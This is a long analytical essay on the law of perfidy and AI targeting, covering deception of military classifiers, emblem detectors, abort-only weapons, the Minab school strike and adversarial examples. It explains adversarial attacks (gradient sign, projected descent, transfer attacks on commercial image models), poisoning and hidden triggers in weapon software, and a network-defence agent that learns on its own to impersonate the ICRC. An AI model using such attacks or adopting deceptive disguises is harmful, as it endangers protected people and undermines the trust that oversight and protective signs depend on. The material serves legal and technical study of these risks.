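In March 2026 Israeli commandos landed in eastern Lebanon and fought Hezbollah and local fighters in the town of Nabi Chit. Lebanon's health ministry counted at least 41 dead, according to Central FM. The Lebanese army's commander, Rodolphe Haykal, alleged that the commandos wore uniforms similar to his army's and used ambulances similar to those of the Hezbollah-linked Islamic Health Authority (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Israeli military at first did not officially comment on the specifics, Egypt Independent reported.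 It then confirmed the raid and said the commandos were searching for the remains of Ron Arad, an airman who disappeared in 1986, according to the Telegram channel manniefabian (2026).

If Haykal is right, wearing the uniforms may have breached the customary rules on foreign uniforms. Perfidy would be harder to establish, because the killing has to result from the betrayal. Hezbollah said its fighters had watched the helicopters arrive and that the clash escalated after the force was exposed, which suggests that any disguise had failed by then. As for the ambulances, a vehicle with a health organization's logo can lead people to believe it is medical, but Article 38 covers it only if it also displays the red crescent or another recognized sign.

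In the other case, a US military aircraft attacked a boat in the Caribbean on September 2, 2025, killing 11 people. The Trump administration said the boat was smuggling drugs. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues reported for The New York Times in *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* that the aircraft had nonmilitary paint and no military markings, and carried its weapons inside the fuselage. It flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it.

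Perfidy is an issue only in an armed conflict, and the administration says the US was in one with drug cartels. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) rejects that claim and regards the boat strikes as extrajudicial executions, but adds that attacking from an aircraft disguised as civilian would be unlawful even if there were an armed conflict. The US Navy's manual, quoted in The Independent's *Plane used in Venezuela boat strike ‘painted to look like civilian aircraft’*, explains that "attacking enemy forces while posing as a civilian puts all civilians at ..."

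*Perfidious planes?* (2026), an article on a Duke University website, sets a stricter test, requiring both acts that lead the target to believe the plane belongs to a protected category and a specific intent to betray that belief. Missing markings are not enough to meet that test. Henderson and colleagues' account of the marking rules supports this conclusion. They find that military aircraft must carry markings in wars between states, but they know of no similar rule for other conflicts. The case for perfidy therefore depends on the paint and on what the crew meant it to achieve.

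An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the plane already had its civilian paint before the operation. Other officials said it belonged to a fleet that the Air Force uses when the usual military grey would be a disadvantage. The Pentagon told the Times that all its aircraft are reviewed for compliance with the law of armed conflict. The White House defended the strike without addressing perfidy, according to a later version of the Times report archived by Airwars.

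The plane's transponder broadcast a military identity throughout. Experts told Savage and colleagues that this made no difference, because the people on the boat probably had no equipment to receive the signal. An air-defence system with a receiver would have identified the plane correctly. Conversely, a plane with military paint and a false medical code would deceive such a system but not people who could see the plane.

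### Whether software can "believe"

White, Kwik and Velenczei argue that existing law already covers deception aimed at a machine. They first acknowledge that Article 37 refers to confidence and belief, and that an AI system has neither, since it turns inputs into outputs by statistical inference. If those words require a human mind, an army could deceive its enemy's software and kill people without committing perfidy.

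They answer by looking at the purpose of the ban, which is to keep signs of protection reliable so that armies can safely respect them. A sign becomes less reliable when software acts on a fake, just as when a soldier does. They therefore propose a functional test, under which a system relies on a signal if the signal leads it to act as the duty to protect requires. Their scenario meets this test, since the weapon held its fire because the surveillance system had classified the convoy as medical.

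The remaining premises limit the claim. The intent must belong to people who designed, deployed or directed the deceiving system, so nobody has to decide whether software can intend anything. The deceivers must also exploit the other side's restraint to harm people, so a fake medical convoy that destroyed only unmanned vehicles would fall outside the definition. Within these limits, White, Kwik and Velenczei see such a convoy as traditional perfidy carried out by new means. In their view, a pilot who broadcasts protected signals to get past an air-defence system and then drops bombs that kill people already commits perfidy.

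The argument depends mostly on the functional test, and Kwik himself preferred the opposite view in 2024. He took "adversary" in Article 37 to mean a human being, reasoning that a machine merely executes its programming and cannot be fooled. He acknowledged that the system could instead be treated as an extension of its user's will. He also thought perfidy was easier to argue when a human operator cancels a strike because of what the system reports. The human-only reading fits the ordinary meaning of "believe" and the principle that courts are supposed to read the definition of a crime narrowly.

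If perfidy requires deceiving a person, guilt can depend on how the victim has set up its own equipment. Suppose two armies with identical software meet the same fake convoy. In one, an officer sees the word "medical" on a screen and calls off the strike. In the other, the weapon accepts the label automatically. The deceivers did the same thing in both cases and may not have known which arrangement they faced, and the same number of people died. Yet only the first case would be perfidy. It is hard to see why the officer's glance at the screen should matter legally, so the functional reading, under which both cases are perfidy, seems better, at least where the deceiver sends a recognized signal.

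White, Kwik and Velenczei also rely on the "compliance paradox", the worry that faithful compliance invites abuse. An enemy can probe a system that applies a rule consistently, work out what triggers it, and repeat a successful trick against a whole fleet. This makes machines vulnerable, even though some writers expect them to resist perfidy better than soldiers do because they feel no sympathy for people who appear wounded or try to surrender. If the law permitted such tricks, states would have a strong incentive to make their systems disregard protective signs.

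The paradox is a good reason to want a ban but weaker evidence that the 1977 text contains one, although lawyers interpret treaties in light of their purpose. The convoy would still be unlawful under the human-only reading, because Article 38 prohibits misuse of the medical signals that the treaties recognize, whether a person or a machine receives them. The human-only reading leaves the largest gap when the deceiver uses no recognized signal.

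### Noise that a classifier reads as an ambulance

Suppose the convoy broadcasts what sounds like random noise instead of a medical code, and the enemy's classifier labels the convoy as medical. Adversaries can construct such inputs because a classifier may respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. Article 38 does not apply because no emblem is present, and the rules on nationality are irrelevant here, so only the article on perfidy is left of the three.

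Noise that fools a fully automatic weapon is not perfidy on the human-only reading, but it can be on the functional reading. White, Kwik and Velenczei reason that if attackers deliberately engineer an input to make a system treat them as protected, and then exploit the result, the effect is much like using a false emblem. They apply the same reasoning to a cyber-agent that associates certain traffic metadata with a humanitarian organization, even though metadata is not a protected sign.

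The functional reading is harder to apply here because it has to distinguish the noise from camouflage. Kwik's distinction between passing for a civilian and merely going undetected helps. People who only want to go undetected often can't find out how the enemy's system labels them, because they have no access to it. A soldier might wear a patterned uniform to become invisible to the system and unknowingly be classified as a medic. Kwik thinks intent to abuse the law would be easier to establish when the deceiver chose the label. By the same logic, a soldier who wanted only to disappear looks more like someone in camouflage.

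But some weapons may have no label for protected objects. Three systems might each fail to fire at a truck because of the same painted pattern. The first labels it an ambulance, the second labels it background, and the third has only two outputs, "target" and "not a target". For the first system, the functional test gives a clear answer if the painters knew about the label. For the second, the pattern is camouflage. For the third, nobody can tell whether the weapon held fire because it classed the truck as protected or because it detected no target. White, Kwik and Velenczei accept that the line between perfidy and electronic warfare will be harder to draw in practice. Designers could make it somewhat easier by giving protected categories separate labels and recording which label led a weapon to hold its fire.

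### An agent that finds the trick by itself

White, Kwik and Velenczei limit their claim to deliberate deception. Kwik and Wiese consider deception that nobody planned, using the example of a network-defence agent that learns to pose as the ICRC. The question is whether the agent's owners have misused the emblem when they neither ordered nor foresaw the disguise. The disguise is not perfidy if it is purely defensive, because it does not kill, injure or capture anyone.

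Kwik and Wiese conclude, in what they call an initial assessment, that the owners' ignorance makes no difference, because the prohibition is absolute and requires no result. They quote a leading commentary, under which there is a breach "whether or not deception was consummated". The owners would therefore be in breach as soon as the agent put up a fake site marked with a red cross. By the same reasoning, it does not matter whether the disguise fools a human analyst or another AI agent.

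The wording of Article 38 supports this for the red cross and red crescent. The support is weaker for the emblem of cultural property, because the treaty prohibits only deliberate misuse of that emblem. If the agent had discovered that museums suffer fewer attacks, its owners could argue that they had not deliberately misused the emblem. A breach by a state also differs from a crime by an individual, which normally requires guilty knowledge or intent.

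Whether the disguise is lawful depends on whom the agent imitates. Kwik and Wiese think it may lawfully pose as an ordinary civilian network for purely defensive purposes, since that is closer to camouflage. Lawyers disagree about whether it may pose as the enemy's network. Some think using enemy insignia is unlawful only in support of an attack, while others follow the broader wording of Article 39, which also prohibits using them as a shield. Rewarding an agent only for reducing attacks does not train it to choose a lawful disguise over an unlawful one.

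Kwik and Wiese suggest additional training with human supervision to rule out certain domains, signs and addresses while leaving the agent free to find other defences. They warn that this is technically difficult because the agent has so many possible actions and observations. A list of forbidden signs may also be incomplete. An agent barred from displaying the ICRC's emblem could still learn to imitate the ICRC's pattern of traffic, if attackers avoid that too. Kwik and Wiese also recommend that protected organizations adopt digital emblems backed by certificates, which an agent would be very unlikely to fake.

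If a learning system made the same discovery while directing armed vehicles, and people died, it would matter much more that nobody had planned the deception, because perfidy requires an intent to betray. White, Kwik and Velenczei leave open what standard of recklessness or foreseeability should apply, and they expect states to claim that a deception was an unforeseen by-product of learning. Testing that claim would require access to the system and knowledge of earlier design choices. But the excuse ought to weaken once operators have seen the tactic in the system's records and left it running, because they can no longer claim not to have foreseen it.

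### When deception redirects an attack

Deceiving a weapon can also make it fire at the wrong target. In 2024, Kwik mainly asked who counts as the attacker when this happens. Under the law of war, the attacker must verify targets, take feasible precautions and refrain from strikes whose expected civilian harm would be excessive. If an enemy uses a pattern to redirect a weapon toward civilians, each side could say that the other was the attacker, and neither would take on those duties.

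Kwik's solution depends on what the person using the countermeasure intends or can foresee. The table gives his answers for the main purposes a countermeasure might have.

| Purpose of the countermeasure | Is its user the attacker? |
|---|---|
| Turn the weapon on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Turn the weapon on civilians | Yes, and the attack is unlawful |
| Make the weapon waste its fire on anything else | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
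| Make the weapon less accurate in general | Yes, if the harm is reasonably foreseeable |
| Make the weapon overlook one's own soldiers | Usually not |

In Kwik's earlier example, the force that hands out patterned bags at a village market is therefore an attacker whichever motive it has. If it wants the turret to kill villagers, it is attacking civilians and may be committing a war crime. If it only wants the turret to waste ammunition, it can still foresee that villagers will be carrying the bags.

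This goes further than the *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts. Under the manual, responsibility shifts to someone who deliberately steers an enemy weapon toward chosen targets, or who intends it to hit civilians or fire indiscriminately. Someone who only foresees indiscriminate fire may breach general duties of care, but the owner of the weapon remains the attacker. Kwik objects that the owner often cannot detect the pattern until it has taken effect. If the person who planted it has no attacker's duties, nobody able to protect the civilians has a duty to do so.

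Foreseeability is harder to apply to indirect harm. In the Second World War, false British intelligence reports led Germany to bomb civilian neighborhoods by mistake. Kwik assumes that Britain wanted to divert the bombs from military targets and did not want homes destroyed. The lawyer William Boothby calls this kind of redirection a "parry" and does not think it makes the defender an attacker. For Kwik, that would depend on how clearly the defender could foresee where the violence would go. Someone who corrupts a weapon's training data a month before its use may not know where the owner will deploy it, so the corruption is less likely to count as an attack. Someone who plants a hidden trigger in the weapon's software and chooses when to set it off has far more control and is the most likely to count as an attacker.

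Both sides always have obligations. A person whose countermeasure falls short of an attack must still take constant care to spare civilians, and may not use a pattern that will obviously cause a weapon to attack indiscriminately in a crowded street, but does not have to weigh incidental civilian harm against the military gain. The weapon's owner must keep monitoring the system and intervene if it becomes dangerous, even if the enemy broke the law first.

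Kwik also considers a pattern that makes a weapon detect dozens of civilians who are not there, so that it aborts a strike on a military compound. His first instinct is that this does not count as using human shields, despite the resemblance, because no real civilian is in danger, but he thinks the opposite view is arguable.

Whether deceiving a machine counts as perfidy depends on what the deceiver intended, which will be difficult to prove. Kwik suggests inferring intent from the technique. A hidden trigger that makes a turret fire at a particular moment leaves little doubt that someone wanted that result. A painted pattern leaves more doubt, and its owner can remove it afterward. The only remaining evidence may then be in the logs of the army that operated the weapon.

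## Teaching a system to recognize protective signs

A weapon's log can show that it held fire because of a red cross only if engineers have trained the weapon to recognize one. People learn the shape at a glance, but a fast-moving weapon's camera may capture the emblem on a tent roof as a few blurred pixels, at night and through smoke. Engineers may also have very few pictures of such scenes for training.

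### Building an emblem detector

A team that wants a drone's cameras to find the red cross, red crescent and red crystal begins by collecting images. *A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) recommends using several kinds of aircraft and both daylight and infrared cameras, with as many night scenes as day scenes and a wide range of weather, terrain, altitude and image resolution. It suggests footage from recent wars as the standard for realism, and video games, films and computer-generated scenes to fill the gaps. Five viewing angles, four distances, day and night, clear air and smoke, and two types of camera make 160 combinations, so 50 images of each would require 8,000 images.

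Distance limits how much detail an image can contain. In an image 4,000 pixels wide, taken with a 40-degree field of view, a one-metre emblem is about 55 pixels wide from 100 metres away, 11 from 500 metres, and one from five kilometres. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* also warns that a colored marking may not stand out to a pilot who attacks with an infrared sensor. If the red and white areas look equally warm, the cross doesn't appear in the image, and more training images won't help the system recognize it.

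Next, people draw a box around each emblem and label it. The team should label the emblem separately from the legal status of whatever carries it, because almost anyone can see whether a picture contains a red cross, but whether a truck is protected may depend on what is inside. Simple rules can also combine separate labels. In the field-hospital demonstration described earlier, the detector drew one box around a tent and another, inside the first, around a red cross. A simple rule can match the cross to the tent because one box is inside the other.

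The detector is a neural network, a formula f_θ with millions of adjustable numbers θ, called weights. A *loss* L(f_θ(x), y) measures how far the network's output for an image x is from the image's label y. Training repeatedly takes a batch of images, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. Hinck and colleagues suggest starting from a network that already recognizes other things, which reduces the number of new images needed. They also note that drones and missiles have little computing power, so the team may have to remove parts of the finished network. The team should then test the smaller version again.

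Someone who tampers with the training images or labels can plant errors in the system. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network* therefore proposes that developers protect the data, never start from weights of unverified origin, and hand over all the training data with the system so that others can rebuild it.

The team then adds counterexamples. A detector trained only on red crosses and empty fields may respond to anything red and white, so the training set also needs pictures of English flags, Swiss flags, pharmacy signs and road markings, all labeled as something else. Known fakes are harder to use. A picture of a marked truck with a gun barrel sticking out from under its canvas can train the network to treat that combination as suspicious. But if nothing visible distinguishes a fake from a real ambulance, labeling the fake "unprotected" only lowers the detector's scores for both.

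Finally, the team chooses the threshold, using images that were not used in training. Suppose there are 200 scenes with a genuine emblem and 10,000 without one. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector misses 30 emblems and reports 20 that aren't there. At 0.05, it misses 8 and wrongly reports 300. If a missed emblem is 20 times as bad as a false report, the lower threshold is better, with a total harm of 460 against 620. But genuine emblems may be much rarer among the objects a weapon is about to attack. With only 10 for every 10,000 other objects, the same error rates give a harm of 308 at the lower threshold and 50 at the higher one. The right threshold therefore depends on how common genuine emblems are in the field, which the team may know only roughly.

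### Rare signs and shortcuts

Emblems are also rare in ordinary battlefield footage, which makes them hard to learn. If 100 frames out of 100,000 contain one, a detector that never reports an emblem is right on 99.9% of frames. Training lowers the average loss, and errors on those 100 frames barely affect it.

A common remedy is to multiply the loss on the emblem frames by a weight w. If r is the ideal score without the weight, the ideal score with it is

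r′ = wr / (wr + 1 − r),

which is above one half whenever r is above 1/(1 + w). For w = 20 that is 1/21, exactly the threshold derived earlier for M = 20 and F = 1. A team that has weighted the loss in this way should leave the threshold at one half, because lowering it too would count the harm of a missed emblem twice. Weighting does nothing for variety, though. If the 100 frames all come from three hospitals, the network will fit those three hospitals more closely and may still miss a fourth.

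Scarce and uniform examples also encourage *shortcuts*, cues that appear alongside the category in the training data but don't define it. For example, most of the hospitals in the pictures might use white tents, while the army camps use green ones. White tents are visible from much farther away than an emblem 11 pixels wide, so a network can reduce its loss faster by relying on the tents. It will do well on new pictures of the same kind, but it will miss an aid post in a cellar with a red cross over the door and classify an ammunition store under white canvas as protected.

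Developers can look for a shortcut by changing one thing in a picture at a time. If they erase the cross and the score drops only from 0.97 to 0.95, the network is relying on something else. They can then add pairs of pictures to the training data that differ only in the emblem, so that tents no longer predict the label. These methods work only for cues that somebody has thought of. People are poor at guessing them because vision models tend to rely on different features than people do, according to earlier research cited in *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020).

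### A weapon that can only refuse

Recognition this imperfect might still be worth having if the system could use it only to call off attacks. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, propose such a system, which they call "minimally-just" AI or MinAI. Humans choose the target as before. The weapon carries a detector for protected symbols, protected locations and signs of surrender, and aborts if it unexpectedly perceives one in the target area. Galliott and Scholz contrast this with "maximally-just" AI, which would judge whether each proposed attack is permissible, including whether the expected civilian harm is proportionate. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

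1. Existing weapons hit protected people and objects by mistake.
2. Software can already recognize some protected signs and places.
3. Software that can only stop an attack avoids the hardest moral judgments and the errors that come with them.
4. Enemy countermeasures do not cancel the benefit.
5. States are therefore morally obliged to develop such weapons.

Good evidence shows that such mistakes already happen with existing weapons. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network*, which Scholz co-wrote, describes an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were harmed. Human error caused the vast majority, because soldiers either missed signs that civilians were present or mistook civilians for fighters. The paper also reports attacks on hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen that had given armies their locations and displayed a protective sign. An abort system might have saved some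 of these people, but an emblem detector would help only a minority of civilians, because most don't wear an emblem.

The later paper adds the field-hospital demonstration and some trials on recognizing surrender. A detector in those trials picked out a person with a white flag, another with hands behind the head, and two people with raised hands at a distance from a rifle. These abilities are real, and vision systems have improved since. But the argument depends on how often the detector would miss an emblem in smoke or at a steep angle, and successful pictures don't show that.

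The proposal's most attractive claim is that stopping an attack is morally simple. A MinAI weapon never selects a new victim, so the only mistake it can add is to spare a target wrongly. That mistake can still lead to deaths, as it did with the disguised convoy. A missile that aborts its attack must also destroy itself or steer away without hitting anyone else. The people choosing targets may check less carefully once they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes. Galliott and Scholz worry that operators of more ambitious systems could lose their skill at moral decisions, but they don't apply a similar worry to their own system.

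In answer to objections about countermeasures, they argue that if an enemy damages the detector in self-defense, the weapon no longer needs it, because a humanitarian object would not behave that way. This assumes that whoever damages the weapon is also its target. An air-defense battery that protects a whole town could blind the weapon's camera and leave it heading for a clinic. They add that anyone who disabled the detector to cause a humanitarian disaster would be committing a crime, and that such a disaster could happen only if the attacker had already neglected the target's legal status. That is true, but the detector was meant to catch that neglect.

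Galliott and Scholz call an enemy's use of false emblems perfidy, although it is only emblem misuse unless it results in death, injury or capture. They suggest checking suspicious sites with the Red Cross, but this could miss genuine units because a ministry may control use of the emblem. The condition that the sign be *unexpected* is a better answer. If an army already knows a cross is fake, it can set the weapon to expect it, and the weapon will continue its attack. However, the same rule could allow an attack on a real hospital if a planner mistakenly believes it has lost its protection, and it does not help against fakes the army has not yet discovered.

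Galliott and Scholz cite a dispute over altered stop signs to argue that laboratory results overstate the danger of patterns that confuse vision systems. They want open access to detectors and to images of emblems in real surroundings, so that researchers can keep testing the software under realistic conditions, poorer countries can afford it, and arms companies that ignore it come under moral pressure. Open release would also give attackers a copy to practice on, so designers must assume the enemy knows the detector well. That risk seems acceptable if the alternative is a secret detector that few people have tested.

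The argument supports building and testing abort systems, and a state could include them in the legal review that Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons, as Galliott and Scholz recommend. Whether every weapon should carry one now depends on how many ambulances the detector saves, how many armed trucks it spares and how carefully people keep checking their targets.

### What military systems learn now

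*A Feasible Precaution Ignored*, an April 2026 article in Just Security, argues that American targeting software has been moving in the opposite direction. Developers train it mainly to find threats, using data mostly from combat against lawful targets. Aid workers can resemble those threats because they travel in armored convoys, work from guarded compounds, use a lot of radio equipment and talk regularly with armed groups. Many display their organizations' logos, which no treaty lists as protective emblems. The evidence supports some of the article's claims better than others.

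| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The US Defense Department has no specific requirement that targeting algorithms recognize aid workers | Stated as a fact about current policy |
| Military training data lack protective emblems and aid logos | Inferred; the markings "appear to be absent" or count as background noise |
| Military tests do not check whether algorithms recognize the markings | Presented as a consequence of the gap in the data |
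| Algorithms took water jugs for car bombs in two fatal strikes | Speculation; the article concedes that nobody outside can know how the targets were chosen |

The strikes in the last row happened in Kabul in August 2021 and in southern Lebanon in November 2023. The first killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, and the second killed a grandmother and three granddaughters. Before each strike, people had loaded water jugs into a car. The US developed its Maven software partly to spot preparations for car bombings, so the jugs could have matched a pattern left over from old data. The software would then have relied on a shortcut to recognize threats, mistaking heavy containers for explosives. But people can make the same mistake without software, and two similar cases are not enough to tell whether software or people made it here.

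Just Security proposes a pass/fail test in which a targeting algorithm fails if it recommends a strike when a protective emblem is present. Commanders would also have to confirm before deployment that the system can handle local aid groups and civilian conditions. The ICRC would convene a group to set standards for training data, and Congress would require the military to disclose when algorithms contributed to civilian harm. The article bases the duty to take such precautions on Additional Protocol I and customary law, but the United States has not joined the Protocol, so the argument depends on the customary rule.

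The test is sensible and doesn't depend on the speculation about water jugs. If the inference about training data is wrong, existing systems will pass and little is lost. But a system that hardly ever recommends anything would also pass, as would one that simply avoids white tents. The test needs scenes with emblems in unusual places and scenes with lawful targets that resemble marked sites. It also needs more than a few dozen scenes, because a system could pass that many and still fail dangerously often.

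### The school in Minab

An attacker can fail to recognize a protected site even when nobody is trying to deceive them. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children, and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. Other death counts are higher.

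The Minab school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards but was physically separate. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) reports that the target coordinates came from outdated intelligence that still labeled the building as military, although journalists later identified it as a school from open sources. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to doubt the label. An analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators found two central failures, a missed note from the analyst and military systems that did not communicate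 with each other.

Accounts of AI's role have changed somewhat. In March, Semafor's sources blamed people, and an early internal finding quoted by Völkerrechtsblog attributed the strike to "human error" and denied that the technology had caused the misidentification. In October, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school among its recommended targets after military records labeled it a Revolutionary Guards facility. They also said some staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg reported that civilian-harm specialists never assessed the site. According to EconoTimes's summary, Bloomberg described a human decision process and did not claim that software ordered the attack.

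These accounts are compatible, because Maven could have processed a false record as designed and people could then have trusted the result. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials give a similar picture of the whole war, in which systems mostly worked as programmed and humans may have been unable to keep up. But the details about Minab rest largely on unnamed sources. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported the demand in July, and the Pentagon had still not released its findings by October 23.

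An emblem detector would probably not have saved the school, because the red cross marks medical services, not schools. Galliott and Scholz also suggest loading the positions of schools into weapons. That could have worked if the list had been more up to date than the target database, but a list drawn from the same old records would have repeated the error. If developers had used those records to label satellite images for training, they would have labeled the school a military base and made the classifier slightly worse at recognizing other schools.

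### Markers made for machines

Designers can also adapt the sign, which was designed for human eyes, to machine sensors. Hinck and colleagues propose a "cross-frequency" emblem that weapons could detect with several kinds of sensor. They estimate that systems recognize a passive sign from about 100 metres, while radar signals carry for 1 to 100 kilometres.

A beacon would constantly broadcast a hospital's position and a code. An approaching weapon would compare that position with its own and query a database to check whether a protected site is registered there and whether the code is authentic. It would then send a radio request to an electronic tag at the hospital. If the tag responded, the weapon would abandon the attack and leave the area. Hinck and colleagues think the beacon and weapon could communicate up to 30 seconds before impact, which might give some people time to leave the building.

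A beacon avoids the problems of smoke and darkness, but a weapon needs the right receivers and a connection to the database, and an enemy can conceal the hospital by jamming the beacon from a distance. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a human could decide unclear cases. They also describe a marker that needs no transmitter. Some cruise missiles navigate by comparing the ground's shape with a stored map, so an army could arrange the tents of a large field hospital in a cross of standard dimensions that the missiles' altimeters would detect.

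Because medics on foot can't carry a radar beacon, Hinck and colleagues consider marking weapons instead. Every hand-held weapon would carry a radio tag, and anyone without a tag would count as protected. All manufacturers would have to take part, and armies would have to add tags to every existing weapon. Even then, fighters would have strong incentives to remove or shield their tags. Doing so would be easy and cheap and could gain them protection, while keeping the tags could help an enemy find them.

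Salman and colleagues take a different approach and design the surface of an object so that an existing vision system recognizes it more easily. Training a network means changing its weights θ to lower the loss. They keep the weights fixed and change a printed patch δ instead:

δ* = argmin L(f_θ(x + δ), y).

The procedure pastes a patch onto training pictures at random positions, sizes and angles, calculates how each pixel of the patch affects the loss, and adjusts the pixels to reduce the loss. The result is called an "unadversarial" object because attackers use the same calculation with the sign reversed to make objects harder to recognize.

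On a standard image collection, a patch covering 5% of the picture raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across 15 kinds of image damage, none of which the researchers had used to design it. They also printed patches on an ordinary inkjet printer, taped them to four objects and photographed the objects with a phone. The classifier's accuracy rose from 22% to 83% for a toy racing car, from 67% to 83% for a model plane, from 39% to 56% for a coffee pot and from 22% to 44% for an eggnog carton. In a simulation, a drone landed more reliably in bad weather on a specially patterned pad.

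Salman and colleagues did not test protective emblems, and a battlefield would add two difficulties. First, the designers need access to the vision system or a close substitute, so armies would have to share their detectors or agree on a common one. Second, anyone with a printer can copy a patch, so it would raise the detection rate for disguised trucks as well as ambulances. The earlier truck example showed that this can attract enough fakes to outweigh the benefit. A patterned emblem therefore mainly helps prevent accidental misses.

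### Surrender and injury

The law also protects people who surrender or are too badly hurt to fight, and they usually display no emblem. Hinck and colleagues treat their condition as a passive sign that the attacker has to recognize. They suggest training software to classify a person's posture, using examples of people who are fighting, lurking, injured or uninvolved. Body temperature and the course of the battle could serve as further evidence.

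Injury has no standard appearance, unlike an emblem, which has a known shape and is displayed to be recognized. From a drone, a wounded soldier lying still can look just like one waiting in ambush, and the person labeling the footage may be unable to tell them apart. If the labeler guesses, a network trained on those labels will reproduce the guesses. Surrender is somewhat clearer because it is meant to communicate and happens in stages. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network* suggests following a person over time, from holding a gun to dropping it and raising both hands. This sequence contains much more information than a single frame of raised hands.

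The sequence is also harder to exploit than a motionless body, since an ambusher gives up almost nothing by lying still. Someone who wants to surrender loses little by leaving a rifle behind and walking into the open, while someone who plans to attack gives up both weapon and cover. In Spence's terms, the signal is harder for an impostor to send, at least if the detector checks for hidden weapons. Hinck and colleagues propose training the classifier against a second network that generates misleading images, but they warn that an enemy could still work out which postures or movements the software treats as signs of protection and teach soldiers to perform them.

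## Inputs built to fool the classifier

Soldiers need time to learn to fake a surrender convincingly, but an adversary with a copy of the recognition software, or of similar software, can calculate how to change an image so that the software misclassifies it. Some of these changes are too faint for a person to notice.

An *adversarial example*, in the broad sense that Gilmer and colleagues adopt, is any input that an attacker designs to make a classifier err. Much of the research uses a narrower definition. Take an input x with the true label y, which the classifier f labels correctly, and fix a set S(x) of changed inputs for which y is still the right answer. An adversarial example is any x′ in S(x) for which f(x′) ≠ y. The most common set allows each pixel to change by at most ε:

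S(x) = {x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i}.

If pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, a typical ε, the most that any pixel may change, is 8/255, or about 3% of the range. A picture of a truck still shows a truck after such a change, so a classifier that now labels it an ambulance is wrong. The requirement that the true label stay the same excludes real changes, such as when a crew switches from carrying weapons to carrying the wounded.

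### How tiny changes add up

Consider a classifier that gives a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels the score

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b

and answers "ambulance" when s is above zero. Suppose that every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02 and that a certain truck scores −3. The standard conversion, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns that into a 4.7% probability of being an ambulance.

Changing one pixel by 0.03 moves the score by only 0.0006. But an attacker who knows the weights can brighten every pixel that has a positive weight and darken every pixel that has a negative one. Each of the 10,000 changes then raises the score, for a total increase of 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 6. The truck now scores +3, which the classifier converts into a 95.3% probability of being an ambulance.

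Random speckle of the same strength typically moves the score by only about 0.06, a hundredth as much, because its effects mostly cancel out. A classifier that handles random noise well, such as dust on a lens, can therefore still fail against an adversary.

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that small changes to an image could fool a classifier. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy soon attributed this weakness to the fact that neural networks behave roughly linearly over short distances, and they based an attack on that explanation, the fast gradient sign method. It calculates how the loss responds to each pixel and shifts every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), this takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the network. A stronger attack, projected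 gradient descent, takes many small steps and returns to the allowed set whenever a step leaves it.

### Choosing the wrong answer

An attack on a classifier is *targeted* if the attacker wants a particular wrong label, and *untargeted* if any wrong label will do. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) writes these goals as f(x′) = y\* and f(x′) ≠ y, where f is the classifier, x′ is the altered input, y\* is the label the attacker wants, and y is the correct label.

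Spoofing is targeted, because a truck crew that wants an ambulance's protection gains nothing if the classifier labels the truck a bus. Concealment is usually untargeted, since an ambulance loses its special protection under any other label. But concealment is targeted when the attacker wants the weapon to fire at the ambulance, because the classifier must then assign a label that the weapon treats as a target. If a classifier has only two labels, targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

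A targeted attack, which tries to make a classifier give a particular wrong answer, is generally harder than one that accepts any wrong answer. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs of ten public figures to make each pass for each of the other nine, then showed the 90 altered images to four commercial AI models that answer questions about images. The models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases but named the intended one in only 22% to 54%. Zhang and colleagues calculated the changes using publicly available image software and relied on similar systems making similar mistakes, a technique that dates from 2016. They had no access to the commercial models' internals, so keeping a detector secret is only a partial defense.

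### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss low. *Adversarial training* looks for weights that keep it low after an attacker has changed every image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

In the inner part, the attacker finds the allowed version of each image with the highest loss. In the outer part, the developer chooses the weights that make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average. In practice, developers attack a batch of training images, adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions, and attack again, because the new weights have new weaknesses. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits the min-max formulation to Madry and colleagues, whose 2018 paper also set the standard test on small photographs with ε = 8/255.

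In the linear example, the inner problem has an exact solution. The worst allowed change moves the score in the wrong direction by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, so adversarial training favors small weights and a few strong cues over thousands of weak ones. This probably explains part of the accuracy lost on ordinary images, where weak cues are useful. No known efficient method always solves the inner problem for neural networks, so developers train against the worst change their attack finds.

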